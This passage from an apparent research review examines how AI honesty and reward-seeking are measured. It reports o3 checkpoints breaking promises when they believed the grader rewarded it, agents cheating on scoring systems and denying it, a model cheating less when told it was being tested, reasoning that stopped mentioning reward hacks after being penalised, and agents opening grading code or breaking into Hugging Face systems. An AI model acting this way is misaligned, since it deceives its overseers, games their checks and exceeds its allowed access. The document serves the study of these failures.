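The main subject was a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across four checkpoints, the average gap grew in every comparison that involved the grader. It changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This is useful discriminant evidence, because a model that had only become more responsive to the documents should have shown larger gaps in both kinds of comparison. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

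In a further experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table gives the rate at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
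| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint did much better than the early one on the honesty test when the model believed its grader rewarded honesty, but much worse when it believed the opposite. Developers who tested only under the first belief would have missed the decline. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which involved falsifying reports to regulators.

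These results do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released, which had further training. The documents were artificial and may have affected behavior in ways unrelated to the grader. For example, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before reading any, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

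There were signs of reward-seeking even without any added documents. One late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the checkpoint answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, advises developers to look for reward-seeking at checkpoints during training rather than wait for the finished model.

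### Newer models cheat less

In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked.

In December the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a shortcut that fooled the scoring system or defeated the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of trials and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The July and December tests used different tasks, so comparing them cannot measure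 the improvement. Still, the low rates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models show that training capable agents does not have to make them cheat often.

A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognize tests of cheating. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. They took the shortcut at these rates:

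| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one without the line, and 46 points less often with it. About half of the 46-point improvement therefore depends on telling the model about the test. The other half is still substantial, unless Fable 5.2 sometimes recognized the test without being told. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one task and the one change of wording that seemed most likely to reveal something.

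peralice also ran a wider benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan's test gave those two models identical rates. The two measures of cheating disagree about how the models compare, so developers should probably not treat either as a measure of honesty in general. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating also took a form that was easy to overlook. It made false statements about the numbers its solutions used, and peralice at first assumed that the automatic grader had flagged these solutions by mistake.

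### When a measure becomes part of training

A developer who has a good measure of honesty will want to train on it. But a policy can score well either by being honest or by being dishonest in ways the measure doesn't detect, and training reinforces both. Once nearly every policy passes, passing is very weak evidence that a policy is honest.

Google had an accidental demonstration of this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Before that, the reasoning had been a good place to look for shortcuts because the model usually mentioned them there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

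| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features associated with reward hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggested that it had increased. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features did, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

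This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not generalize. In a similar Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning was a promising but fragile way to monitor models, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

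Holding every good measure out of training has a cost too. If a measure would help to produce an honest policy, leaving it out makes an honest policy less likely in the first place. The odds that a policy is sound after it passes a check are

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a sound policy passes / chance that an unsound one passes)

Training on the measure can raise the first term while pushing the ratio toward 1. These figures are invented:

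| | Held out | Trained on, large benefit | Trained on, small benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs that produce a sound policy | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Sound policies that pass | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Unsound policies that pass | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Policies that are sound, among those that pass | 82% | 90% | 61% |

The check has become almost useless in the second column, yet a policy that passes it is more likely to be sound than in the first column. In the third column, a policy that passes is much less likely to be sound. Training on the measure is the better choice here only if it makes more than about 81% of runs sound.

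Developers cannot tell from the measure itself which column they are in, because almost everything passes once they train on it. The case for training on one good measure therefore depends on keeping a second one out of training to check with, ideally one that works by a different method.

Even a held-out measure becomes less useful if developers use it too often. In the first column, 45% of policies fail. A developer who keeps retraining until one passes is doing best-of-n sampling on whole policies instead of answers, and will eventually select an unsound policy that happens to pass. It is better to use the failures to find which training methods produce unsound policies.

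OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train on honesty while avoiding the problem in Google's run. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report of any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. OpenAI rewards this report only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut does not lower the reward for the main answer, and the model has one less reason to hide it. The grader still has to recognize an honest confession, so the approach works best for faults that somebody can verify.

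### Which checks survive

Skeptics can argue that the checks will become least reliable when developers depend on them most, because a proxy or policy usually looks better than it is when these assumptions fail. Judges who share errors agree more often, and persuasive outputs win more approval. A policy that recognizes a test behaves well during it, and a policy trained on a measure scores well on it. In each case, developers would see improving results, and collecting more of the same data would make them more confident.

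These results can also be read more hopefully, because researchers detected all of the failures, often with the methods that the failures are supposed to defeat. Højmark and colleagues used models with known tendencies and a discriminant comparison. Google noticed the rise in unmentioned shortcuts by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, two measures of the same thing. Debate improved people's judgment, and Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without any mention of a test.

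The two sides disagree mainly about whether success on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them. The optimists seem right about coding, mathematics and other work whose results people or programs can check. The skeptics currently have the better case about outputs that nobody can judge, because all the favorable evidence comes from substitute tasks whose outputs somebody could judge.

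The difficulties also affect some methods more than others:

| Difficulty | Method it weakens most | What still works for checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's outputs change | Convergent and discriminant validation, because a correlation describes only the outputs used to calculate it | Recalculating the correlations at each checkpoint |
| Methods share errors | The multitrait-multimethod matrix, because a shared bias can pass as agreement about the construct | Adding a method that uses no language model, such as running the code |
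| Nobody can judge the outputs | Held-out human judgment | Having people check the requirements and a program check the result |
| The policy recognizes tests | Adversarial test data, because contrived items are the easiest to recognize | Ordinary tasks with known answers |

Adversarial items keep most of their value for testing a fixed reward model, because it does not behave differently during a test. The last row applies when developers use these items on the policy itself. It may also apply to an LLM judge that can tell an artificial item from a real one.

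Checkable tasks have their own weakness, because an agent may be able to access the checker. On some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples. Goodfire describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. An answer key is reliable only if the agent can't read or change it, so developers have to test the grader's security as well as its accuracy.
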